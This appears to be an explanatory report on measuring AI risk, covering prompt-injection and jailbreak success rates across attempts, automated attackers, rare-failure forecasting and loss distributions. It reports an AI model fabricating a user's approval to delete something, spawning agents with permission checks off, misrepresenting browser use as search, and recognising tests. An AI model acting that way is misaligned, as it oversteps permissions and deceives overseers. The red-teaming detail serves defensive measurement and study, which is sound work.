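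Halder and colleagues measured the curves for several open models, with and without automatically generated text that makes harmful requests more likely to succeed. They call this text a prompt injection, but the usual term is "jailbreak" when the attacker is the user. Success grew roughly as a power law without the text, but adding it made the curve exponential for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The curve for a stronger model from OpenAI stayed close to a power law even with the text added. They suggest that the outcome depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

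The formula is sound given its assumptions, but a developer can't easily use it to certify a model as safe. With a floor of 0.1%, the exponential term has hardly any effect in the first 100 attempts, so a test of that length can't distinguish a curve that flattens out from one that continues to 100%. The formula also assumes that the attacker repeats the same kind of attempt. The formula is more useful for choosing between repairs. Requiring a person's approval before an agent sends a file outside the company can bring the success probability of some tasks very close to zero, which removes the floor, while a filter that lets through one attack in a thousand on every task leaves a floor in place.

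### Where current models stand

A benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers measures how often attacks succeed within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The attacks come from public competitions in which people tried to hijack agents. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept attacks that worked on many models. The planted instructions are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. Anthropic published results for 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in July 2026 and followed in September with an edition of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

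| Edition | Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| July | Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| September | Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| September | Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| September | Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |

In July, an attacker with one attempt was more likely to hijack OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than an attacker with 15 attempts was to hijack Opus 5. The ratio between the two models still depends on the number of attempts, since an attacker was about 15 times as likely to hijack Sol as Opus 5 with one attempt and ten times as likely with 15. If each attempt against Sol had the same 3.1% chance of success, 15 attempts would have given a success rate of 38% instead of 20%, so Sol's weaknesses must also have been concentrated in some scenarios. The test set-up could explain part of the gap between the developers, because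 Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts more than doubled between the two editions. Anthropic had added new scenarios and attacks, and its safety filters now passed some requests to an older model. In the September edition, Opus 5's rate was almost five times Fable 5.1's 1.0%. Comparing Fable 5.1's September rate with Opus 5's 2.0% from July would make the difference appear only twofold.

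Fable 5.1's low rate is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, and in one of those five the older Opus 4.8 was answering in its place. The success rate after 15 attempts also varied by kind of work. It was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding, and 0.0% when it used other tools. For a company whose agent operates a screen, the 4.1% rate is the relevant one.

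Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1 and found that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it reported. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) quotes a robustness of 97.13% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol against instructions hidden in material the model reads. If the remaining 2.87% is the attack success rate for one attempt, the rate over 15 attempts could be anywhere from 2.87%, if attacks succeed on the same tasks every time, to 35%, if all tasks are equally vulnerable. A second success rate, measured at a higher number of attempts, would narrow this range.

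### A better attacker instead of more attempts

In coding, 15 attempts from the benchmark's fixed set of attacks hijacked Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time. An attacker who prepares for the target can succeed much more often, as CAISI's hijacking experiments showed on an older model. The September system card compares two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on the same 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. The target models had thinking switched on and no probes to detect injected instructions.

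| Model | Original attacker: attempts that succeeded | Original attacker: scenarios broken in 200 attempts | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% |

A stronger attacker can do better with one attempt than a weaker attacker does with 200. Against Opus 5, the original attacker broke 68% of the scenarios when it had 200 attempts at each, while the stronger attacker succeeded on 91% of single attempts. The stronger attacker's single attempt also did better than the original attacker's 200 against Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.

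The models' robustness ranking also changed. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 under the original attacker, but was the easiest of the four to hijack under the stronger one. Anthropic attributes much of this to the filters that pass suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. Under the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 was answering in every successful attack on Fable 5.1, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. The 56.87% rate therefore describes the product that customers use but is weak evidence about Fable 5.1 on its own, and a team that knew only the rate might retrain the wrong model.

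Both versions of Shade practised on the 40 scenarios that Gray Swan then used for the test. Anthropic regards the stronger version as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. That expectation is reasonable for attackers who know nothing about a company's systems, but it is less reassuring for widely used products, because anybody can buy a copy and practise on it privately. An attacker who does so may need only one attempt on the real target, and the practice won't appear in the target's logs.

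Developers are also building stronger attackers because the older tests are no longer informative. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play and notes that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) measured how the attacker's skill affects success by having language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 500 pairings of attacker and target. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The gap between the two models' scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test predicted the success rate fairly well. If this relationship holds, the likelihood of a jailbreak rises whenever a better attacking model becomes available, even if the target never changes.

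The law describes jailbreaks and doesn't necessarily apply to other attacks. In the coding test for prompt injection, Sonnet 5 was far harder to hijack than the more capable Fable 5. How a developer trains and protects a model can evidently matter more than its general capability.

Working time is a natural measure of effort for human attackers, whom Anthropic has found to be consistently better than automated systems at discovering creative attacks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A universal jailbreak is a method that works on a wide range of harmful requests. The experts succeeded against both models, so a test that recorded only success or failure would have scored the two the same.

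Hours of work are a better measure than attempts of how hard a universal jailbreak is to discover, but not of how hard it is to reuse. Once somebody publishes one, the next person can copy it in a minute. Seven hours of expert work is an obstacle to a curious teenager only while the result stays secret. The likelihood rating should therefore change when a method becomes public, and AIVSS's threat multiplier correctly makes this adjustment.

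Results from public competitions combine the effects of skill, time and repetition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the 13-model hijacking contest that CAISI also described and that Gray Swan's benchmark is based on. Its 272,000 attempts come to about 21,000 per model if spread evenly, and the average participant made fewer than 700 across all the models, so the total isn't the *k* of any one campaign. Participants could also learn from each failure, so their attempts weren't independent, although the formulas for ASR@k assume they are. Participants hijacked every model at least once, but the contest results can't be used to calculate the probability that one criminal will hijack one company's assistant.

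### Attackers who get caught

All these curves describe an attacker who can keep trying without being stopped. In practice, a provider may ban an account that keeps sending harmful requests, and a company may block a sender after the third suspicious email.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt gets the attacker stopped with probability *d*. The attacker continues until one or the other happens. The chance that the attack ever succeeds is:

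$$\frac{p}{p+d(1-p)}$$

Each attempt at Attack B from the earlier example has a 0.8% chance of success (*p*), so an undetected attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. If one failure in 100 gets the attacker banned, the chance of eventual success falls to 45%. If five in 100 do, it falls to 14%, and the campaign lasts about 17 attempts on average. Attack A has a 5% chance of succeeding on the first attempt and no chance after that, so detecting failures doesn't affect it. B remains more dangerous than A unless more than about 15% of failures lead to a ban.

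Better detection is therefore a repair even if *p* stays the same. Raising *d* from 1% to 5% cuts B's chance of success from 45% to 14%, whereas halving *p* would cut it only to 29%. A team that judges repairs by ASR@1 would see no benefit from better detection.

But *d* is hard to estimate, and the calculation assumes that a banned attacker can't return. Many can open another account or send the next email from a new address. Twenty people who each make five attempts get as many tries as one person who makes 100, but each is less likely to be caught. A person experimenting on an open model that runs on their own computer can't be banned. The company's logs are the best place to start estimating *d*. If its staff have never noticed a failed injection, either nobody has tried or *d* is close to zero, and it would be unwise to assume that nobody has tried.

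### Attackers who choose their targets

The number of attempts also depends on what other targets the attacker has. In Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5, 100 attempts at one task had a 63% chance of at least one success. One attempt at each of 100 different tasks would have produced nearly five successes on average. An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is should therefore move on early, while one who wants a particular company's files has to keep trying. As a result, companies with the same weakness face different numbers of attempts.

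In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), Cox examined how US agencies scored terrorism risk by multiplying the probability of an attack on each target by the target's vulnerability and the likely damage. Cox objected that intelligent attackers choose their actions based on what they learn, including what the defender has protected. The probability of an attack therefore depends partly on the defender's decisions, so an assessor can't estimate it first and then use it to make those decisions.

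The same thing could happen to the invented company. Suppose it faces 100 campaigns a year to steal customer files through its assistant. In 95 of them, attackers hide instructions in emails, and 10% succeed. In the other five, they use uploaded documents, and 8% succeed. The company loses files about 9.9 times a year, nearly always through email. An assessor would rate the email attack "likely" and the document attack "rare".

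The company installs an email filter that cuts the success rate of email attacks to 1%. If attackers carry on as before, successful thefts fall to about 1.4 a year. If all the email attackers switch to documents, the total is 8, and if half of them switch, it is 4.7. The document attack was rare only because email worked slightly better, so repairing the email failure at the top of the queue changed the likelihood of the document failure below it.

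Ranking the repairs separately also leaves out their combined effect. If attackers always switch to the easier route, the email filter alone prevents about two thefts a year, a document filter alone prevents none, and the two together prevent about nine.

Cox recommends modelling the two sides' choices together. For each set of defences it could afford, the company works out the attacker's best response, then chooses the set for which that response does the least damage. The damage depends on the money lost per success as well as the success rate. The method can be too pessimistic, since many attackers reuse whatever exploit they have and don't know which filters a company runs. It also doesn't help with failures that involve no attacker. Blocking malicious emails won't make the assistant misquote delivery charges more often, so the likelihood of that failure stays the same even as the likelihoods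 of other failures change.

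## Failures too rare to appear in tests

A persistent attacker can turn a small chance per attempt into near-certain success, and ordinary use can do much the same without an attacker. People query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*), and a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per run would occur, on average, about 1,000 times in a billion runs. The invented company's assistant answers 240,000 delivery questions a year and would produce the same failure about once every four years, so the failure would be rare for the company but not for a large provider running the same model.

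When failures average one per million, the chance of at least one in any particular million is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Angell and colleagues treat this chance as equal to the average number of failures, but the two are close only when both are far below 1.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers run a system *n* times and see no failures. If the failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

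$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes *n* test runs without failing, the rule of three gives 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. If the true rate were higher, such a test would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million clean runs.

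*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a 2026 public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an AI assistant and trick it into leaking a secret file. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few lines of instructions never to reveal credentials or run code because of an email. Nobody obtained the secret in about 6,000 attempts. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is about 3/6,000, or 0.05%.

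That bound assumes 6,000 independent attempts. If each of the roughly 2,000 participants mostly sent variations on one idea, the number of participants is the better value for *n*, and the bound triples to 0.15%. The same problem affects laboratory tests. Anthropic reports that in 110 browsing scenarios, with ten attempts each, no attack on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded when "auto mode" safeguards were on. The bound is 0.27% if *n* is the number of attempts and 2.7% if it is the number of scenarios.

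The bound also applies only to attempts like the ones people made. Willison still advises against using such an assistant where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, thinks an attacker who patiently exchanges 20 emails with the assistant is more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once, and suspects that weaker models would have failed. The caution is justified, since attacks on an unprotected Opus 4.6 in computer use succeeded in 17.8% of attempts, more than 300 times the bound from the email challenge.

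### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no failures is more informative if the testers also measure how close each run came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such near misses to forecast failures among far more queries than they test.

A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get a refusal on the first try, although one would produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. Testers can estimate the probability by sampling many answers. For one exact sentence, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text.

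The largest of these probabilities usually account for most of the risk. Suppose 9,999 queries each have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a failure and one query has a 10% chance. The expected number of failures is about 0.1, and practically all of it comes from the one bad query. A test of 1,000 queries would probably miss that query, but a deployment with a million similar queries would include about 100 like it. The forecast therefore has to estimate how bad the worst query in 100,000 will be from the worst few in 1,000. (Jones and colleagues also found cases in which many small probabilities added up to a high total risk without any single bad query.)

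To make the extrapolation easier, they convert each probability *p* to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A higher score means a higher probability. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, shows that the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel type. If so, the share *S* of queries that score above *ψ* follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once *ψ* is high enough:

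$$\log S = a\psi + b$$

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The last step converts this score back to a probability. In the invented example below, the score rises along the line by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability | Source |
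|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |

A test that took one answer from each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures. It would also have found none of a kind whose line rose much more slowly, so both kinds would look equally rare, but the forecast can rank the more dangerous one first.

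Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics, using several Claude models from 2024. They also gave a model 100,000 sets of job instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and they forecast the total risk for up to 500,000.

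For the dangerous information, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so even a large ratio could be a small absolute difference. Still, a team shouldn't choose between two failures based on a single forecast for each unless the forecasts are several orders of magnitude apart.

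Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, although a model could phrase the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

Sampling whole answers is expensive when harmful ones are rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, sample *k* answers from the altered version, and correct for the alteration:

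$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the original and altered models give answer *x*, and *h* is 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

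### Where the forecasts break

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the test queries and the "deployment" queries all came from one model, which wrote 100,000 queries from a single set of instructions. Real users' queries are more varied. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts that had been flagged as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

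Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. A tail that is curved instead of straight can make it too high or too low. And if the test lacks some rare kind of dangerous query, the forecast will be too low, because the line describes only the common kinds. In one of their experiments, especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually included none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually included at least one, so changing how the line was fitted to the 44 scores could not reliably correct the forecast.

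Their solution is to retrain the model so that its worst scores follow the line more closely. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in that experiment. On the toxic prompts, where they used a gentler version that changed the model very little, it cut the error by a factor of 3.2. But a more predictable model isn't necessarily safer. When they trained without a constraint against raising the risk, the forecasts improved while the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

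Small differences in wording can matter as much as different kinds of query. Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase harmful questions without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, an open model, rose from about one in a million to 19%. They then used 30% of the rephrased questions as a test set and predicted the worst cases among the other 70%, which stood in for deployment. The predictions were good, but this was a fairly easy test, because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set and a random split probably put versions of the same question in both.

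Another approach is to choose an artificial set of prompts and measure rare failures within it precisely. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026) generate prompts by a fixed random process, keep the ones that produce the most extreme answers, explore similar prompts, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps a tenth of the prompts, the final group represents one in 1,000 of the original set. The researchers needed as few as 200 runs to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The results allow fair comparisons between models, but they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

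A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to label records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better during it. But if it does, the near misses will look too mild as well, and a forecast based on them will be too low.

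### Rates from real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, avoid much of this problem by replaying real conversations. They take users' past conversations with an older model, remove the last answer, and have the new model write a replacement. The share of bad replacements is their forecast of how often the new model will misbehave, and they check it against real use after release. Among 20 kinds of misbehaviour, their forecast for GPT-5.4 was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2. The forecast was too low mainly because the replay didn't reproduce the real system closely enough.

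Most forecasts were much closer, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's. They did better than that assumption in eight of the eleven categories whose rates changed by at least half.

Replaying conversations also doesn't help with the rarest failures. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

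After release, developers can count failures in real use. Anthropic's automated monitoring found that Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes got around restrictions to finish a user's task. In one case, the model needed the user's approval to delete something and supplied a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic puts such workarounds at less than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. Attempts to start other agents with their permission checks turned off made up less than 0.001%.

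At a million completions a day, a rate of 0.01% means 100 cases a day, or 36,500 a year, and a rate of 0.001% means ten a day. These counts are upper limits because Anthropic gives only upper limits for the rates. The unit matters here too, because if an agent needs 100 completions for each task, a rate of 0.01% per completion could affect almost 1% of tasks.

These figures don't apply directly to other companies. The monitored traffic was Anthropic's own internal use and included some test runs, so it may differ greatly from what customers do. The monitor can also miss cases, and if it caught only half, the true rate would be twice the measured one. But not every case caused harm, because other safeguards blocked several of the commands Anthropic describes. The upper limits are also too coarse to rank models, since Anthropic gave the same figure of under 0.01% for Opus 5 in July.

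The hypothetical company can apply the rule of three to its own logs. If the assistant answers 240,000 questions in a year without leaking a file, the upper bound on its leak rate is 3/240,000 per question, or an average of three leaks a year at the same volume. To support the company's own estimate of a 20% chance of at least one leak a year from clean logs alone, it would need more than 13 years without a leak, and it will have replaced the model many times by then.

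## From one impact rating to a distribution of losses

An impact rating assigns the same number to every leak, but some leaks cost far more than others. So even if the company knew exactly how many files its assistant would leak in a year, it wouldn't know how much it would lose.

### The same attack on different victims

A successful prompt injection may cost nothing if the agent can only read pages, but it could empty a bank account if the agent can move money. In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched a service that lets agents trade on users' accounts. According to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, the service has no built-in loss limit, so users have to set their own. The same bad trade might cost one user $50 and another $50,000. Anthropic considers injections especially dangerous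 when an agent can both read private data and act for its user, because an attacker then has data to steal and a way to get it out.

An attack on an agent can harm parties other than its user. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built StakeBench, a benchmark that measures how attacks affect different parties in a simulated online shop. They gave agents ordinary shopping tasks and hid instructions in places where a reviewer or seller could write, such as product reviews. Some attacks harmed the user, for example by causing an unwanted purchase or leaking an address. Others harmed sellers, through false ratings or cancelled orders, or the shop itself, for example by sending the agent into a loop. They ran 264 cases, including attacks typed directly into the agent's instructions, three times on each of four combinations of agent and model. The models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5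 Flash, are no longer current. The table shows the average results for hidden instructions.

| Party harmed | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| User | 50% | 19% |
| Seller | 58% | 37% |
| Shop | 47% | 35% |

Attacks on users disrupted the task least often. A shopper who receives the right goods may never find out that the agent also leaked an address, so the same failure can recur many times before anyone reports it. Wang and colleagues add that one hijacked run typically harms several parties. That is partly because they labelled every hidden attack on a user or seller as harming the shop too. But counting only users' losses would still miss what sellers lose.

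The attacks that succeed most often may cause smaller losses. In one test, the hidden text told the agent to buy a product the attacker preferred. When that product was the kind the user wanted, the attack worked 71% of the time on one agent and 79% on the other. When it was a different kind, the rates were only 31% and 28%. A shopper who gets the wrong brand of coffee has usually lost less than one who gets a television instead of coffee. Suppose the wrong brand costs the user $5 and the attack works 75% of the time, while the wrong product costs $500 and the attack works 30% of the time. If both attacks are equally common, the expected loss is about $77 per attack. Multiplying the average success rate by the average loss gives $133, which is far too high.

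StakeBench records whether harm occurred but not how large the losses were. It can help a team list the possible victims, but the team has to estimate their losses separately.

### Building a loss distribution

A loss distribution gives the probabilities of all possible total losses over a stated period. A team can build one with a short program:

1. Draw the number of events in a year.
2. Draw a loss for each event.
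3. Add the losses to get the year's total.
4. Repeat this many thousands of times and sort the totals.

The mean of the totals is the expected harm. The 95th percentile is the amount that the total did not exceed in 95% of the simulated years. The exceedance curve plots the share of years in which the total was higher than each amount.

For the number of events, a common choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate *λ*:

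$$P(n \text{ events}) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^n}{n!}$$

Suppose the invented company expects an average of 0.2 leaks a year. About 82% of years would have no leak, 16% would have one, and just under 2% would have more. Suppose also that 90% of leaks cost £20,000, 8% cost £150,000 because the file contains bank details, and 2% cost £1 million because the assistant sends out the whole customer list. The average loss is £50,000 per leak, or £10,000 a year. The company's earlier estimate, with a 15% chance of losing £40,000 and a 5% chance of losing £80,000, also averaged £10,000 a year. However, the two exceedance curves are very different.

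| Chance that the year's loss exceeds | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 20% | 18% |
| £50,000 | 5% | 2.1% |
| £100,000 | 0% | 2.0% |
| £500,000 | 0% | 0.4% |

The typical leak costs £20,000, so its impact rating would still be 3. But the most expensive 2% of leaks account for 40% of the expected harm. A team that knew this might first stop the assistant from opening the whole customer list, even if that hardly changed the number of leaks.

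The simulation needs many repeats to show such rare losses. A run of 100 simulated years has a 67% chance of containing no million-pound leak, while a run of 100,000 years would include about 400 years with one. More repeats reduce random error, but they can't correct a bad guess about how often the assistant would send out the whole list.

Insurance researchers use the same kind of curve. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) simulates a cyberattack spreading through an insurer's customers. After 100 days, median total claims are about €51.5 million, and there is about a 6% chance that total claims exceed €55 million. In this model, the total varies little once an attack is under way, so the insurer's main uncertainty is whether an attack will happen.

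### Two risks with the same average

Suppose an agent makes an average of 100 payment errors a year, each costing $10,000. A separate security flaw has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss. Each risk costs an average of $1 million a year.

| | Payment errors | Security flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Mean yearly loss | $1 million | $1 million |
| Median yearly loss | $1 million | $0 |
| Standard deviation | $0.1 million | $9.9 million |
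| Chance of losing more than $1.2 million in a year | About 2% | 1% |
| Chance of losing more than $10 million in a year | Practically 0% | 1% |
| Chance of no loss in ten years | Practically 0% | 90% |

The errors would cost more than $10 million only if the agent made over 1,000 of them in a year, which is practically impossible if they are independent and average 100 a year. A company with $10 million in reserves can pay for the errors indefinitely, but the security flaw could bankrupt it.

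On a five-point scale, an assessor might give the errors a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 2, and the flaw a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5. The errors would then score 10 and the flaw 5, although their expected harm is equal. Neither the scores nor expected harm shows which one threatens the company's survival, so the company needs the exceedance curve. Past losses are a poor guide because there is a 90% chance that the flaw caused none in the last ten years.

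### Heavy tails

Real cyber losses vary even more than the invented company's leaks. In the data behind *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 85% of events cost less than $2 million, but the mean loss was about 160 times the median and higher than at least 90% of the losses. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because rare extreme losses make up so much of the total.

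A simple model of heavy tails is the Pareto distribution. If *m* is the smallest loss it covers, the chance that a loss *L* exceeds some larger amount *x* is:

$$P(L > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A smaller tail index *α* means a heavier tail. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. With an index of 0.65, a loss ten times as large is only about 4.5 times as rare. Losses between $10 million and $100 million therefore add more than twice as much to the average as losses between $1 million and $10 million, and the next tenfold range adds more than twice as much again. If this pattern continued forever, the mean would be infinite, as it is for any index of 1 or less. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found tail indices below 1 across business sectors, using losses from 2008 to 2020.

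No company can lose an infinite amount. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) points out that nobody can be sure a real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model, and that modellers can cut the distribution off at some limit. But that limit then largely determines the mean. The table uses an index of 0.65 and a smallest loss of $10,000, and counts any loss above the limit as equal to the limit.

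| Largest possible loss | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $29,000 | $125,000 |
| $100 million | $29,000 | $700,000 |
| $10 billion | $29,000 | $3.6 million |

Even a long record of incidents may not help the company choose the limit. If the true limit were $10 billion, there would be a 78% chance that none of 100 incidents cost more than $100 million. The company would have a good estimate of the median loss but a very poor estimate of the mean.

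Sometimes a company can set the limit itself. If a spending cap lowered the largest possible loss from $100 million to $1 million, the average loss per incident would fall by 82%, even if the agent failed just as often.

Events that hit many organisations at once also seem to have a heavy tail. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They measured an event's size by the number of victims who made claims, and found that events ten times larger were five to seven times rarer. By extending this pattern to events 100 times larger than any in their data, they estimate that one costing $100 billion to $250 billion will happen about every 206 years, or a chance of roughly 0.5% a year. The pattern is plausible, but extrapolating it that far gives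 only a rough idea of the risk. They also had to assume that the number of victims who made claims tracks the total loss.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, estimates that the crypto industry is hit by three or four hacks a day (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). At four a day, a year's hacks would have to average $4.3 million each to cost as much as this one theft.

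According to Binance's incident report, summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the theft took five months to prepare. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced the engineer's computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they invited another engineer to interviews at a company that didn't exist, then sent a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script that emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes, then moved on to others. The FBI blames a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor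 for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies it.

It is hard to say how much of the $6.3 billion to count as a loss from AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the AI tool was the new element and that none of the other steps required a model. One reasonable approach is to estimate how likely the attackers were to succeed without the tool. If they had an 80% chance of reaching the wallets some other way, the tool accounts for 20% of the loss, or about $1.3 billion, and if they had no other way, it accounts for all of it. But the fake interview may have been just as necessary, so a database of recruitment scams could also include the whole loss, and adding its total to that of an AI loss database would count the same money twice.

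Even the size of the loss depends on when it is measured. By 3 November, companies and authorities had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. If Binance recovers all of it, the net loss will be about $3.45 billion. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses, so the company should bear most of the cost.

### Failures that happen together

The payment errors in the comparison with the security flaw were independent of one another. If one faulty update made the agent get every payment wrong for a week, a year with more than 1,000 errors would no longer be practically impossible.

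Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. On average one agent fails each year, whether the agents fail independently or all at once.

| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically 0% | 0.1% |

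If 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and each failure costs $10,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year whether the agents fail independently or all together. If they fail independently, a year with $100,000 in losses is extremely rare. If they all fail together, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $10 million. Most real cases lie in between, and even weak dependence matters when there are many agents. A correlation of only 0.01 between any two agents' failures raises the standard deviation of the yearly number of failures from 1 to 3.3. This increase in variance is the same design effect that makes repeated runs on one prompt less informative than runs on different prompts.

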